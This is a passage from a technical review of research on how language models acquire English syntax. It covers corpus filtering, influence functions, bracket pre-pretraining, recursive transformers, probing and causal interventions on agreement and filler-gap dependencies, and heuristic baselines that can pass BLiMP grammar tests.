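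One of the useful sources was a simple word-order statistic. Adjectives follow "a" about 15 times as often as numerals do, which favours "a beautiful five days" over "a five beautiful days" without any knowledge of the construction. Balancing the two frequencies also affected the simple four-word models. Removing phrases like "a few plums" and "6 months is a long time" hardly affected those models, so the transformers had probably learned something more abstract from these phrases.

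The variety of the examples also mattered. Misra and Mahowald split the 2,448 phrases into halves, one with more varied adjectives, numerals and nouns than the other. Models trained on the more varied half gave higher scores to new phrases, except when the halves differed only in how varied their numerals were.

This experiment qualifies the text-composition explanation. A model can learn much of a rare construction from a small corpus that has no examples of it, if the corpus has enough related constructions. Direct examples still added 23 points, although there were only 2,448.

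### Removing direct and indirect evidence

Patil, Jumelet and colleagues (2024) applied the same approach to a wider range of grammar in *Filtered Corpus Training (FiCT) Shows that Language Models can Generalize*. They removed all the sentences containing a particular construction from a corpus, trained new models on the rest and tested them on the missing construction. For example, a model might never see a subject with a prepositional phrase, as in "the keys to the cabinet", and then have to choose verbs for such subjects. *Finding Structure in Language Models* (2024), a thesis that covers the same experiments, reports that filtering had little effect on grammaticality judgments. Transformers predicted text better than LSTMs, but the two generalised about equally well.

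The filters for plural nouns, determiner-noun agreement, and passives removed only sentences that used the construction with words from the BLiMP test. A model could still learn the construction from other words, so these cases test whether it applies the construction to words it hasn't seen used that way.

If direct examples matter so little, models must be learning from other sentences. Dai, Zhou and colleagues (2026), in *Where's the Indirect Evidence?*, set out to find them. They trained five transformers with 67 million parameters on 2.4 million sentences from Wikipedia, following Patil and colleagues' settings, and estimated how much each sentence had contributed to the models' performance on 15 BLiMP phenomena. Retraining a model without each sentence in turn would take millions of runs, so they used an approximation called an influence function:

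f(without sentence i) − f(with it) ≈ (1/N) · qᵀH⁻¹gᵢ

In this formula, f measures error on a set of minimal pairs, and N is the number of training sentences. Moving the parameters along the vector gᵢ makes sentence i less probable, moving them along q increases f, and the matrix H describes how sharply the average training error curves. When gᵢ and q point roughly the same way, training on sentence i improves the model's grammatical choices. Dai and colleagues also divided each result by a measure of the length of gᵢ, so that a few unusual sentences would not dominate the ranking.

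For each phenomenon, they set aside all the direct evidence and took the 60,000 most influential remaining sentences, about 2.5% of the corpus. They then retrained each model without these sentences, using the same starting parameters and training order. For comparison, they removed 60,000 random sentences with matching lengths and word frequencies.

Removing the influential sentences lowered accuracy more than removing the random ones did, for all 15 phenomena in all five models. The extra loss ranged from 3 to 44 percentage points, with a median of about 12. It was also greater than the loss from removing 60,000 direct examples, for the five phenomena that had enough of them. Removing the sentences that were influential for a different phenomenon made hardly any difference (a median of 0.3 points), so the influential sentences were not just good training text in general.

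These sentences often shared part of the construction's structure. One influential sentence for the c-command paradigm, "Several of ESPN's personalities also portray themselves", has a reflexive and a subject of several words but no relative clause. In the 11 phenomena where the comparison was possible, the influential sentences met the structural conditions for direct evidence at a median of 4.7 times the rate of the random ones. Their vocabulary was only slightly closer to the test's.

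This suggests how the total amount of text could matter even when direct evidence does not. A larger corpus contains more of these partly relevant sentences, and a filter aimed at a single construction would not remove them all. Yang and colleagues acknowledge this possibility for PoSH-Bench.

The losses were greatest for phenomena that the models had barely learned, such as "ever" in questions (31% correct before the removal) and reflexives after "it's" (55%). Accuracy on "only" had been 82%, but removing the influential sentences lowered it by 42 points more than the random removal did. The models' apparent knowledge of "only" therefore depended heavily on 2.5% of the corpus. But Dai and colleagues used some of BLiMP's minimal pairs to choose the influential sentences, then measured the drop in accuracy on other pairs built from the same templates. They note that removing the sentences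 may in some cases only have changed the models' preferences for BLiMP's own sentence frames.

### Added examples that do not help related constructions

If a network represents filler-gap dependencies as a single rule, practice with one type should help with the others. Howitt, Nair and colleagues (2024), in *Generalizations across filler-gap dependencies in neural language models*, tested this with an LSTM trained on 90 million tokens of Wikipedia. They compared four constructions:

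- embedded questions, such as "I know what Mary bought today"
- clefts, such as "It is these snacks that Mary bought today"
- topicalization, such as "These snacks, Mary bought today"
- "tough" sentences, such as "These snacks are tough to buy here"

When trained on the original corpus, the network linked fillers with gaps in all of these constructions except topicalization. Howitt and colleagues then added 864 sentences to the corpus and retrained the network. Half were clefts and half were similar sentences without a gap, such as "It is apparent that Mary bought cheese today". The added clefts did not significantly change how well the network handled the basic dependency in any construction, and it still failed on topicalization.

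The effects on islands were mixed. In clefts and embedded questions, the network got better at ruling out a link between a filler and a gap inside a relative clause. It got worse in "tough" sentences, where a filler now raised the probability of a gap about as much inside an island as outside one. In a second experiment, training on 864 topicalization sentences did not fully teach the network even that construction. It learned to assign a higher probability to a gap after a fronted phrase such as "these snacks", but not to assign a lower probability to an object.

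Howitt and colleagues conclude that the network learned each construction separately, from its surface form, and that language learners need a bias specific to language. The first conclusion fits Lan and colleagues' retraining, which helped with the constructions they added, and Zhou and colleagues' finding that transformers learned each dependency mostly from its own examples. The evidence does not establish the second conclusion, because the added sentences made up only about 0.03% of the corpus and all followed one template, and training of that kind seems least likely to teach a general rule. The retrained network was also an LSTM, not a transformer. GPT-2 gave results similar to the LSTM's before retraining, but nobody retrained GPT-2 with the added sentences.

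The result may differ from Misra and Mahowald's because of how similar the constructions look. "A few days" and "a beautiful five days" share most of their word order, so a model can get from one to the other in small steps. Clefts and topicalization share little on the surface, though linguists analyse them in the same way. Small models may therefore generalise well between constructions that look alike but poorly between those that share only an abstract structure.

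### Training on brackets first

A different way to help a network is to prepare it before it sees any English. Hu, Petty and colleagues (2025), in *Between Circuits and Chomsky*, first trained transformers on strings from artificial languages and then on ordinary text, a method they call pre-pretraining. They compared four languages:

| Language | Example | Property |
|---|---|---|
| One kind of bracket | ((())) | Nested |
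| Several kinds of bracket | ([{}]) | Nested, and each kind must match |
| Shuffled brackets | ([{])} | Each kind must match, but pairs may cross |
| Copying | 123123 | The second half repeats the first |

They expected the best language to have hierarchical dependencies and to be one that transformers can learn reliably for strings of any length. According to theoretical work on what transformers can compute, single brackets and shuffled brackets meet both conditions. Matching several kinds of nested brackets is harder because the network has to track which opening bracket belongs to which closing one, and copying has no hierarchical dependencies.

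In the main experiment, a network with 160 million parameters trained on about 665 million tokens of web text. Shuffled brackets worked best, and 500 training steps on them (about 30 million tokens) were enough. Training on brackets for longer made the model worse at English. Hu and colleagues calculated how many English steps each bracket step replaced. For example, if 500 bracket steps and 6,000 English steps gave the same result as 10,000 English steps alone, each bracket step would replace (10,000 − 6,000)/500 = 8 English steps. With a billion-parameter model and 1.6 billion tokens, training on brackets reduced the number of tokens needed to reach the same prediction error by 33%.

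All four artificial languages also raised the overall BLiMP score, whereas the same number of extra training steps on English did not. This supports the inductive-bias explanation, because strings of brackets contain no information about English words. It is unclear how far the benefit extends to hard constructions. When Yang and colleagues trained a model on nested brackets before 10 million words of English, it improved on question formation, but the overall differences on PoSH-Bench were small.

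In *Synthetic Pre-pretraining Survives Scale, but Not as a Grammatical Prior* (September 2026), Yamaguchi, Inaba and colleagues repeated the experiment with larger models and more text. They trained models of 500 million, 1 billion and 3 billion parameters on 21 billion tokens from each of four text collections. They also extended some runs to 100 billion tokens and trained a 7-billion-parameter model. To allow for fluctuations during training, they called an improvement stable only if its average over the second half of training exceeded its standard deviation.

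Training first on shuffled brackets stably improved the average score on ten tests, including reading, science and common sense, in 10 of the 12 combinations of model size and text. BLiMP scores rose in nine combinations, but only one of those increases was stable. Neither syntax nor morphology (the forms of words) improved reliably. In the longer runs, brackets improved BLiMP scores at only 4 of 14 checkpoints, and at one of the other ten the score was 15.5 points below that of the model trained only on text.

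The models did get better at repeating a list of nouns from earlier in a passage, in all 12 combinations. Yamaguchi and colleagues therefore think that brackets teach a network to find a particular earlier item, since each closing bracket has to match an opening one. Training on predicting successive states of a grid of cells, a task with no grammar, produced similar benefits. Training on removing duplicates from a list, which does not require finding a particular earlier position, made the models much worse.

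The two studies may be compatible. Hu and colleagues trained on less than 2 billion tokens, while Yamaguchi and colleagues began averaging their scores after about 10 billion. A bias towards hierarchy could help while text is scarce and then fade as the network learns the same thing from English. But Yamaguchi and colleagues' results weaken the case that brackets teach grammar. Both studies used far more text than a BabyLM corpus contains.

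### Reusing the same layer

With only 10 million words, adding parameters soon stops helping because the network overfits. Gülbahar, Edman and Fraser (2026), in *Squeezing More from Limited Data with Recursive Transformers*, looked for a way to give a network more processing steps without more parameters. In an ordinary transformer, each layer has its own parameters. Their recursive version applies one layer R times:

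h⁽ʳ⁾ = F(h⁽ʳ⁻¹⁾), for r = 1, …, R

Here h⁽⁰⁾ represents the input words and F is the shared layer, which is the same at every step apart from a few small adjustments. A larger R adds computation but almost no parameters. In principle, sharing the layer suits phrase structure because the network could use the same operation to build phrases of every size.

They also reduced the number of parameters used for the vocabulary. A table with 640 numbers for each of 32,768 vocabulary items has about 21 million entries. Storing 192 numbers per item, plus a small table that expands them to 640, takes about 6.4 million.

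The table gives BLiMP scores averaged over three runs.

| Model | Parameters | 10 million words | 100 million words |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary transformer | 41 million | 69.0% | |
| Ordinary, compact vocabulary | 29 million | 70.1% | |
| Recursive, compact vocabulary, R = 16 | 28 million | 71.0% | |
| Ordinary transformer | 1.22 billion | | 79.7% |
| Recursive, compact vocabulary, R = 24 | 124 million | | 80.1% |
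| Larger recursive, R = 24 | 404 million | | 80.7% |

With 10 million words, a recursive network scored about one point higher than an ordinary one with a similar number of parameters and the same compact vocabulary. With 100 million words, a recursive network slightly outscored an ordinary one with ten times as many parameters. Training ordinary networks for more epochs to match the extra computation made them worse, so the computation itself was not the reason for the gains. In a separate series of runs on 10 million words, the recursive networks' average score on BLiMP and two tests of meaning and context peaked at 16 repetitions.

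A gain of one point is small compared with the 11 points that ordinary transformers gained from ten times as much text. The recursive design also helped about as much with predicting the last word of a passage as with BLiMP, so its benefit is not specific to syntax. We also can't tell from the overall BLiMP score whether performance on the hard constructions improved. DuSell and Cotterell's stack networks, by contrast, improved on questions that distinguish the hierarchical rule from the linear one, but only in the artificial language.

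## What the models compute internally

A model can pass every item in a test of a hard construction without following the syntactic rule. For example, a model that makes the verb agree with the first noun in the sentence gets "The keys to the cabinet are" right, although agreeing with the nearest noun would produce the wrong verb. It would get "Near the cabinet, the keys are" wrong, unless it had another heuristic for sentences that begin with a preposition. With enough heuristics, each covering cases where the others fail, a model could match the rule on any finite set of test sentences.

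Researchers can examine the network itself to find out whether one mechanism handles several sentence types, as a general rule would, or each type has its own. They can also find a heuristic that does not show up in the scores, as Ahuja and colleagues did in networks that contained both question rules.

### Stages that an average hides

We can still learn a lot from scoring each sentence type separately. In *Disaggregation Reveals Hidden Training Dynamics*, Michaelov and Arnett (2025) followed subject-verb agreement through the training of the PolyPythia models, which are the smaller Pythia models (14 million to 410 million parameters) trained with ten random seeds each. The table shows how three simple procedures would do on the sentence types in the paper.

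| Beginning of the sentence | Always choose "is" | Agree with the nearest noun | Agree with the subject |
|---|---|---|---|
| "The athlete" | Right | Right | Right |
| "The athletes" | Wrong | Right | Right |
| "The athlete near the bike" | Right | Right | Right |
| "The athlete near the bikes" | Right | Wrong | Right |
| "The athletes near the bikes" | Wrong | Right | Right |
| "The athletes near the bike" | Wrong | Wrong | Right |
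| Average | 50% | 67% | 100% |

If a model used these procedures one after another, its average score would rise with each change, which would look like steady progress. But its score on "The athlete near the bikes" would fall from 100% to 0% and then recover.

The PolyPythia models roughly followed this course. At first they almost always preferred "is", which is 2.5 times as common as "are" in their training text. Between about steps 128 and 512, they began to match the verb to the noun just before it, and their scores fell on sentences where a plural noun came between a singular subject and its verb. Later, scores rose for all sentence types. With other verbs, the models began by preferring the plural form, such as "know", which is about 12 times as common as "knows". Word frequency therefore explains the first stage better than a general preference for singular verbs.

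The timing of the second stage is weak evidence of how much text a model needs. Pythia models process about 2.1 million tokens per step, so the stage came after roughly 270 million to 1.1 billion tokens. Van Schijndel and colleagues' LSTMs mastered simple agreement with only 10 million words, so the delay probably reflects the number of training steps more than a lack of text.

Michaelov and Arnett did not examine the models' internal computations, so the final improvement could mean either that the models learned the rule or that they learned patterns spanning more and more words.

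### Information that is present and information in use

At every layer, a transformer represents each token as a list of numbers, called activations. In probing, researchers train a small separate model, the probe, to predict some property of the sentence from the activations. If the probe succeeds on new sentences, the activations contain that information, though the network may not use it.

One common probe looks for a sentence's whole syntax tree. It learns a matrix B such that, for any two words i and j with activations hᵢ and hⱼ,

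‖B(hᵢ − hⱼ)‖² ≈ number of links between the two words in the tree

Connecting the words that the probe places closest together then gives a tree, which researchers can compare with the correct one.

In *Mechanisms vs. Outcomes*, Agarwal, Jian and colleagues (2025) trained this probe and two others on 32 transformers with up to 8 billion parameters. The accuracy of the trees did not significantly predict a model's overall BLiMP score. For four difficult paradigms, the team also checked whether the probe found the most important link, such as the one between subject and verb. The probe's success on that link matched the model's success on the minimal pair only 40% to 60% of the time, so a successful probe is weak evidence that a model follows a rule.

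Causal intervention tests whether the network uses the information. Researchers change only some activations while the model processes a sentence and check whether its next-word prediction changes. They can replace the activations with their average over many sentences, which removes the information, or with activations from a different sentence, which substitutes that sentence's information.

*Copying Before Suppression* (2026) tested subject-verb agreement at several points in training by replacing the activation at a misleading noun with one from a matched control sentence. If the nearest noun controlled the verb for a while, the replacement should have had a large effect early in training and a smaller one later. The effect was small throughout (0.020 at step 256 and 0.022 at the end). The experiment does not confirm a nearest-noun stage, but the replacement may have missed the part of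 the network where the noun affects the verb.

### Attention heads that track the subject

Attention heads that match grammatical relations, such as those that appeared in BERT-Small above a certain dataset size, may also contain information that the network does not need. In *Do Syntax Heads Influence Model Behavior?*, Timkey and Linzen (2026) tested this in the smallest GPT-2, on four heads that tend to attend from a verb to its subject.

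They used 48 sentence beginnings such as "The woman by the window is". Each had one continuation that suited the subject ("amused") and one that suited the other noun ("dusty"). At the verb, they forced all four heads to attend only to "window" and measured the model's preference for the subject:

subject preference = (P − P_window) / (P_woman − P_window)

P is the probability of "amused" when the only choices are "amused" and "dusty". P_woman and P_window are the values of P after "The woman is" and "The window is". A score of 1 means the model treats "woman" as the subject, and a score of 0 means it treats "window" as the subject.

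The average score was 0.94 in the unaltered model and 0.72 with the heads redirected, so the model still mostly connected the verb with the right noun. Timkey and Linzen then redirected random sets of four other heads and compared the effects in 100,000 simulations. The random heads had the larger effect in 12.3% of the simulations, too many to conclude that the subject-verb heads are special. On a second measure, based on the probabilities of the whole vocabulary, the figure was 3.5%, just low enough to be statistically significant.

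The evidence that these heads matter more than others is therefore mixed. It is also only indirect evidence about agreement, because the sentences already contained the verb. The test measured which noun the model's predicted next word described, not whether the model would predict "is" or "are".

### An agreement mechanism that changes while the scores stay level

Yao, Boguraev and colleagues (2026), in *The Emergence and Sparsification of a Syntactic Circuit*, tested the choice between verb forms. They selected attention heads by their effect on the prediction rather than by where they attend. In a fully trained Pythia model with a billion parameters, they found one head and 18 neurons (individual units in the layers between the attention steps) that carry much of the information about the subject's grammatical number to the verb.

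The agreement score is the logarithm of the ratio of the right verb's probability to the wrong verb's. After phrases like "The keys to the cabinet", it averaged 3.48, which makes the right verb about 32 times as probable as the wrong one. Replacing the activations of the head and the 18 neurons with averages reduced the score to 0.76, a 78% drop. Replacing them with activations from a sentence whose subject differed in grammatical number moved the prediction 83% of the way towards the other verb.

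The same parts also controlled much of the agreement in sentences with relative clauses and in 80 examples from Wikipedia, where averaging them out removed 73% to 86% of the preference for the right verb. This suggests one general mechanism instead of a separate heuristic for each sentence type. It doesn't prove the model follows the hierarchical rule. The subject is also the first noun in all the artificial sentence types, so a head that carried the number of the first noun would pass those tests too.

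Yao and colleagues also followed this model and ten smaller ones through training. Accuracy on agreement was already high by step 2,000, or about 4 billion tokens, and changed little afterwards. But in the billion-parameter model, two attention heads carried most of the information about the subject's number at step 2,000, and a third had become the most important by step 18,000. The number of neurons involved also fell in most of the models. Two models with the same agreement score may therefore compute agreement in different ways.

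### Distributed alignment search

A head or neuron can contribute to many tasks at once, so replacing all of its activations may change more than the grammar. Distributed alignment search looks for a single direction in the activations that carries one feature. To see how it works, take two beginnings of a question:

- "Did the teacher like", which has no filler, so the next word should be an object such as "him"
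- "Who did the teacher like", which has a filler, so the object position is empty and a question mark should follow

The search for a direction that represents the filler has five steps.

1. Run the model on both beginnings and record the activations at the same layer and the corresponding word, for example "teacher". Call them h_base for the sentence without a filler and h_source for the one with it.
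2. Start with an arbitrary direction a, a list of numbers with a total length of 1. The value of the feature in each sentence is aᵀh, the amount of h that lies along a.
3. Give the first sentence the second one's value along a, leaving everything else in its activations unchanged:

   h_new = h_base + a·aᵀ(h_source − h_base)

If each activation had only two numbers, say (2, 5) and (7, 1), and a were (1, 0), h_new would be (7, 5). The model continues from h_new, and training adjusts a to make the question mark more probable while the model's parameters stay fixed. This is repeated with many pairs of sentences, and the finished direction is then tested on new pairs.

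The usual score compares the predictions before and after the change:

odds score = log [p(him)/p(?)] before + log [p(?)/p(him)] after

Suppose the change lowers the probability of "him" from 20% to 2% and raises that of the question mark from 1% to 10%. The ratio of the first probability to the second falls from 20 to 0.2, a factor of 100, so the score is ln 100, or about 4.6. A score of zero means no effect.

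A high score shows that the direction can control the prediction, but not that it represents a filler. The search optimizes only for making a question mark more probable, so it may find a direction unrelated to fillers. Researchers therefore also test the direction on other constructions and on control tasks.

### Structure shared across constructions in a large model

Boguraev, Potts and Mahowald (2025), in *Causal Interventions Reveal Shared Structure Across English Filler-Gap Constructions*, applied this method to Pythia models with 1.4 billion to 6.9 billion parameters. They used seven constructions, including main-clause and embedded questions, relative clauses, clefts and topicalization. They learned a direction from a single construction in some runs and from six in others, leaving the seventh for testing.

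The first control task was subject-verb agreement, which a filler direction should not affect. The second compared transitive and intransitive verbs, as in "the man liked", which "him" can follow, and "the man ran", which a full stop can follow. The possible next words are the same as in several of the filler-gap constructions, but there is no filler. A direction that simply favoured a full stop over "him" would therefore also work on this control.

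In single-clause sentences, the directions affected filler-gap constructions that weren't used to learn them significantly more than they affected either control, at every word position tested. The models therefore seem to process these constructions partly in the same way. By contrast, Howitt and colleagues found that adding clefts to an LSTM's training text did not improve how it handled the basic dependency in other constructions. The results may differ because of the type of network, its size, the amount of text or the method.

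The structure is only partly shared. Transfer was stronger when both fillers were animate, like "who", or both inanimate, like "what", even though animacy doesn't change the grammatical relation. Rare constructions tended to receive more transfer than common ones, but topicalization, which is rare, received little. Directions learned from single-clause sentences also worked poorly in parts of two-clause sentences. In sentences such as "I know who the woman said that the man liked", their effect dropped at the first verb and recovered towards the second, whereas a fully general rule would link the filler to its gap across both clauses.

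### The same method on BabyLM checkpoints

In *Filling in the Mechanisms*, Desai and Nair (2026) looked for the same kind of structure in a model with the smallest GPT-2 architecture, trained on the 100-million-word BabyLM corpus. They compared main-clause questions, which are common in speech to children, with topicalization, which hardly occurs there. A typical topicalized sentence was "Actually, the author the teacher liked."

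They tested 19 checkpoints, saved after the model had processed between 1 million and 100 million tokens. For questions, the highest odds score at any layer was about 0.8 at 1 million tokens and about 3 at 10 million. It passed 8 after around 50 million and reached 10.56 at 100 million. With natural logarithms, a score of 3 means the probability ratio shifted by a factor of 20, and a score of 10.56 means it shifted by a factor of about 39,000.

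At 100 million tokens, the directions also transferred between constructions:

| Direction learned from | Score on questions | Score on topicalization |
|---|---|---|
| Questions | 10.56 | 6.21 |
| Topicalization | 7.82 | 9.79 |

Directions worked best on the construction they came from, with an average advantage of 1.33 across the checkpoints. Desai and Nair had expected better transfer from the common construction to the rare one, but found the opposite. Scores were also 0.67 higher on average when both sets of sentences had animate fillers or both had inanimate ones.

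They conclude that the model learned representations tied to particular constructions and words, and that learners need language-specific biases to learn from as little text as a child gets. But the transfer scores of 6 to 8 are substantial on their own scale, where 3 to 6 is a moderate effect and above 8 is a strong one. The scores in the table fit a partly shared mechanism at least as well as two separate ones. The comparison with children is also loose, because nobody knows what score would correspond to the sensitivity to fillers that experiments find in 18-month-olds.

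A bigger problem for the data-size explanation is that all the checkpoints come from one training run. The checkpoint at 100 million tokens was trained on ten times as much text as the one at 10 million, but also for ten times as many steps. The team also examined later checkpoints, up to a billion tokens, from the period when training only repeated the same corpus. The effects kept growing until they began to level off at 500 million to 700 million tokens, so more training can strengthen them even without new text.

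Some of the rise before 100 million tokens may therefore not come from new text. However, Chang and colleagues trained a model on 10 million words until its predictions stopped improving, and its probabilities still showed little link between fillers and gaps. Applying distributed alignment search to that model would help separate the two causes.

Desai and Nair report no control task and acknowledge that punctuation could affect their results. *Causal Interventions Reveal Typologically Organized Syntactic Mechanisms in Multilingual Language Models* (2026) includes a control that would help. It keeps the test sentences but replaces the expected next words with arbitrary ones. A direction specific to the grammar should have no effect on these arbitrary words.

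Even with good controls, a shared direction could reflect a heuristic. A model that expects a missing object somewhere after any filler would also show transfer between questions and topicalization. The syntactic rule, however, forbids gaps inside islands, and neither Boguraev and colleagues nor Desai and Nair tested these cases. If a model has learned the rule, carrying over the value for a filler should not make it expect a gap after "seeing" in "Who did he trust Jack after seeing".

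### Internal evidence of a heuristic

To show that a model relies on a heuristic, researchers would need to find a part of the network that responds to the misleading cue, and then show that changing this part changes the model's answer. The same change to randomly chosen parts should have less effect.

In networks trained on artificial questions, Ahuja and colleagues found one subset of attention heads that followed the linear rule and another that followed the hierarchical rule. When the training data included examples that fit only the hierarchical rule, they found no linear subset, even after trying 128 search settings. When they added examples that fit only the linear rule, they could not find a hierarchical subset. The training data therefore determined which mechanisms the search could find, as the text-composition explanation would predict.

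A heuristic and a more general procedure can share parts of a network. In *The Heuristic Core*, Bhaskar, Friedman and Chen (2024) studied a BERT model trained to judge whether one sentence follows from another. A heuristic based on shared words would wrongly conclude that "The president advised the doctor" follows from "The doctor advised the president". They searched for smaller subsets of the network that kept most of its accuracy on ordinary examples. Nine attention heads appeared in every subset, including those that failed completely on misleading examples, and four of the nine attended to repeated words.

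Switching off these nine heads made the full model much worse on the misleading examples, though it should have helped if the heads had merely competed with a better procedure. Bhaskar and colleagues conclude that other heads had learned to build on the simple features these nine compute. So finding a part that computes a simple cue is not enough to show that the whole model follows a heuristic.

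Graichen, de-Dios-Flores and Boleda (2026), in *The Grammar of Transformers*, reviewed 337 articles on syntax in transformers that had appeared by July 2025, and found that only 19% intervened on the network. Clear evidence of syntactic knowledge appeared in 85% of the probing studies and 79% of those on internal mechanisms, though researchers may be less likely to publish negative results. BERT and its variants accounted for 58% of all the results, and few studies covered filler-gap dependencies.

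Researchers have found hardly any internal evidence of heuristics in models trained on small amounts of ordinary text. Catteau and colleagues measured what attention heads attend to without changing the heads, and Desai and Nair looked for structure shared between constructions rather than for a misleading cue. The clearest evidence comes from Ahuja and colleagues' networks, which were trained on artificial sentences.

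The reflexives in PoSH-Bench would be a good test of whether a smaller corpus leads to a nearest-noun heuristic. Researchers could train the same network on 10 million and 100 million words for the same number of steps. In "The girl said that the boy who saw the woman likes himself", they could then change each model's internal representation of gender at "boy", the antecedent, or at "woman", the nearest noun. If the smaller corpus does lead to the heuristic, the change at "woman" should affect the choice of reflexive more in the model trained on 10 million words, and the change at "boy" should affect it more in the model trained on 100 million.

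## What a test score shows about the knowledge of a rule

Hardly anyone has looked for heuristics inside models trained on small amounts of ordinary text, so most claims about what these models know rest on grammar tests. A model that lacks a rule can pass a test of it because a heuristic gives the same answers, which makes a small corpus look more instructive than it is. A model can also fail despite having the rule, because something else about the sentences outweighs it, such as unfamiliar words. Those words appear more often in a large corpus, so such failures can exaggerate the benefit of more data.

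### Passing without the rule

In *Evaluating Neural Language Models as Cognitive Models of Language Acquisition*, Vázquez Martínez, Heuser and colleagues compared the BLiMP scores of very simple procedures with those of BabyBERTa, a small transformer trained on about 5 million words of speech to children. One procedure was a 5-gram model, which was trained on the same text and predicts each word from the four before it. They also wrote a heuristic by hand for each paradigm, such as "choose the shorter sentence".

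The hand-written heuristics averaged 84% on BLiMP, BabyBERTa 61% and the 5-gram model 51%. The table shows six paradigms, with scores rounded down.

| Paradigm | Heuristic | Heuristic's score | 5-gram model | BabyBERTa |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| "Anna thinks that she won", not "herself won" | Choose the shorter sentence | 100% | 100% | 43% |
| Scope of "only" | Choose the sentence that begins with "only" | 100% | 80% | 72% |
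| "Ever" in questions | Choose the sentence that begins with an auxiliary | 97% | 41% | 56% |
| "What" with a distant gap | Choose the sentence with a question word | 99% | 25% | 14% |
| Agreement past a phrase such as "of lights" | Choose the longer sentence | 50% | 26% | 29% |
| Agreement across a relative clause | Choose the sentence with an odd number of words ending in "s" | 55% | 28% | 35% |

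The baselines show that a high score on many paradigms is possible without knowing the rule. But the 84% average overstates what a model could achieve with heuristics, because the researchers had seen the test and could choose a different heuristic for each paradigm. The results also don't show that BabyBERTa used these heuristics. In the first paradigm, choosing the sentence with fewer letters is always right, yet BabyBERTa did worse than chance.

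The 5-gram model is a fairer baseline, since it learned from the same text as BabyBERTa and had no access to the test. It did better than BabyBERTa on 18 of the 67 paradigms. Vázquez Martínez and colleagues also trained a 5-gram model on parts of speech. At least one of the two 5-gram models was right on 68% of pairs, which is below the 75% that two models guessing independently would reach.

The paradigm with "what" and a distant gap has a counterpart without a gap, where "that" is correct. BabyBERTa scored 92% on the counterpart, but it also preferred "that" in 85% of the pairs where "that" was wrong, so it scored only 15% on those. Its average over the two paradigms was 53.5%, close to guessing, although the 92% alone would suggest that it knew the dependency.

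In the two agreement paradigms at the bottom of the table, a noun that differs in number from the subject comes between the subject and the verb. The 5-gram model and BabyBERTa both scored far below 50%, as they would if they often matched the verb to the nearest noun. But a high score here would not prove that a model has the hierarchical rule either, because the model could also score well by matching the verb to the first noun in the sentence, which is always the subject.

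### How length can decide a pair

Vázquez Martínez and colleagues recommend a different collection, drawn from sentences that linguists published in a journal and a textbook. It covers 255 phenomena, and people have rated each sentence individually. One pair contrasts "John tried to win" with the ungrammatical "John tried himself to win".

Suppose a model knows nothing about English and gives every word a surprisal of 10 bits. A grammatical sentence of four words then has a total surprisal of 40 bits and an ungrammatical one of five words has 50, so the model passes. If the sentences in a pair differ in length, this model passes whenever the grammatical one is shorter and fails otherwise.

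A common correction is the syntactic log-odds ratio, or SLOR, which filters out the effects of sentence length and word frequency (Lappin, 2026, *LLM and Human Modes of Representation*). Misra and Mahowald adjusted their scores for phrases such as "a beautiful five days" in the same way. If a model has learned only word frequencies, every sentence scores zero, so "John tried to win" no longer scores higher than the sentence it is compared with.

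The correction does not remove every heuristic. On the linguists' sentences, a model that predicts each word from the previous two did about as well as BabyBERTa when scored with SLOR. The comparison was uneven because the two-word model had trained on 100 million words, roughly 20 times as much text as BabyBERTa. Still, a model that uses only the previous two words cannot represent a relation across a clause.

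### Failing despite the rule

Early tests of reflexives gave a model the beginning of a sentence, such as "The bankers thought the pilot embarrassed", and compared the probability of "himself" or "herself" with that of "themselves". Researchers concluded that the models had not learned which noun a reflexive refers to. Hu, Chen and Levy suspected in *A Closer Look at the Performance of Neural Language Models* (2020) that the tests had missed some of what the models knew because some reflexives are more common than others. In one annotated corpus of 950,000 English words, "themselves" occurs 114 times and "herself" only 12.

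With these counts, a model that ignores the context assigns "themselves" 9.5 times the probability of "herself". Suppose another model has learned to make "herself" four times as probable relative to "themselves" when the subject is singular, such as "the girl". After "The mothers said that the girl saw", this model still assigns "themselves" more than twice the probability of "herself", so it fails the test item. The test treats this as evidence that the model hasn't learned the rule, although the model has connected the reflexive with the right noun.

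Hu, Chen and Levy therefore kept the reflexive fixed and changed the nouns before it. Each item has three versions:

- "The mother said that the girl saw herself", where both nouns match the reflexive
- "The mothers said that the girl saw herself", where only the right antecedent matches
- "The mother said that the girls saw herself", which is ungrammatical

A model gets the item right if "herself" is less probable in the ungrammatical version than in both of the others, so random guessing would be right a third of the time. The items used common nouns such as "mother" and "girl". Earlier tests had used professions, most of them stereotypically male, and many of these words were missing from the vocabularies of models trained on little text.

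An earlier study had reported that an LSTM trained on 90 million tokens of Wikipedia scored 55% on reflexives after a relative clause, where chance was 50%. With similar nouns and the new comparison, the LSTM scored 70%, where chance was 33%. This raised its lead over chance from 10% to 55% of the maximum possible. With the new nouns it scored only 45%, so the result depended on the choice of words as well as the method.

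The table shows the results with the new nouns. The last two rows give the scores that two heuristics would get on these items.

| Model or heuristic | Training tokens | "The mothers said that the girl saw herself" | "The mother near the girls saw herself" | "The mother that the girls liked saw herself" |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Small LSTM | 950,000 | 82% | 43% | 16% |
| Network trained on the same text with its phrase structure | 950,000 | 88% | 62% | 24% |
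| Wikipedia LSTM | 90 million | 99% | 75% | 45% |
| Transformer-XL | 103 million | 92% | 71% | 70% |
| BERT | 3.3 billion | 98% | 99% | 70% |
| Match the nearest noun | | 100% | 0% | 0% |
| Match the first noun | | 0% | 100% | 100% |

The two smallest models could not have taken the earlier tests because their vocabulary had only 23,000 words. Their high scores in the first column show that they had learned something about reflexives from less than a million words, but the nearest noun is always the right antecedent in those sentences. When the reflexive followed a relative clause and the nearest noun was the wrong antecedent, both models scored below chance. Once better materials had removed the effect of word frequency, the results looked more like the product of a heuristic than of a rule.

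Transformer-XL, a transformer trained on about as much text as the larger BabyLM corpus contains, scored at least 70% on all three types. Neither heuristic alone could do that. The model may still have combined the two, for example by matching the nearest noun after "said that" and the first noun elsewhere.

Vocabulary also causes problems when researchers compare corpora, because a word that is common in Wikipedia may hardly occur in speech to children. *Is Child-Directed Language Optimized for Word Learning?* (2026) describes how to avoid this by generating a separate test for each corpus from words in comparable frequency ranges. Each model is then tested on whether it can apply a rule to words that appeared in its training data.

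### Nested agreement, with and without examples

A dispute about nested clauses shows that the context of a test can matter as much as its words. Lakretz, Desbordes and colleagues (2022), in *Can Transformers Process Recursive Nested Constructions, Like Humans?*, tested GPT-2 and RoBERTa models of several sizes on sentences such as these:

- "The keys that the man holds are …"
- "The keys that the man near the cabinet holds are …"

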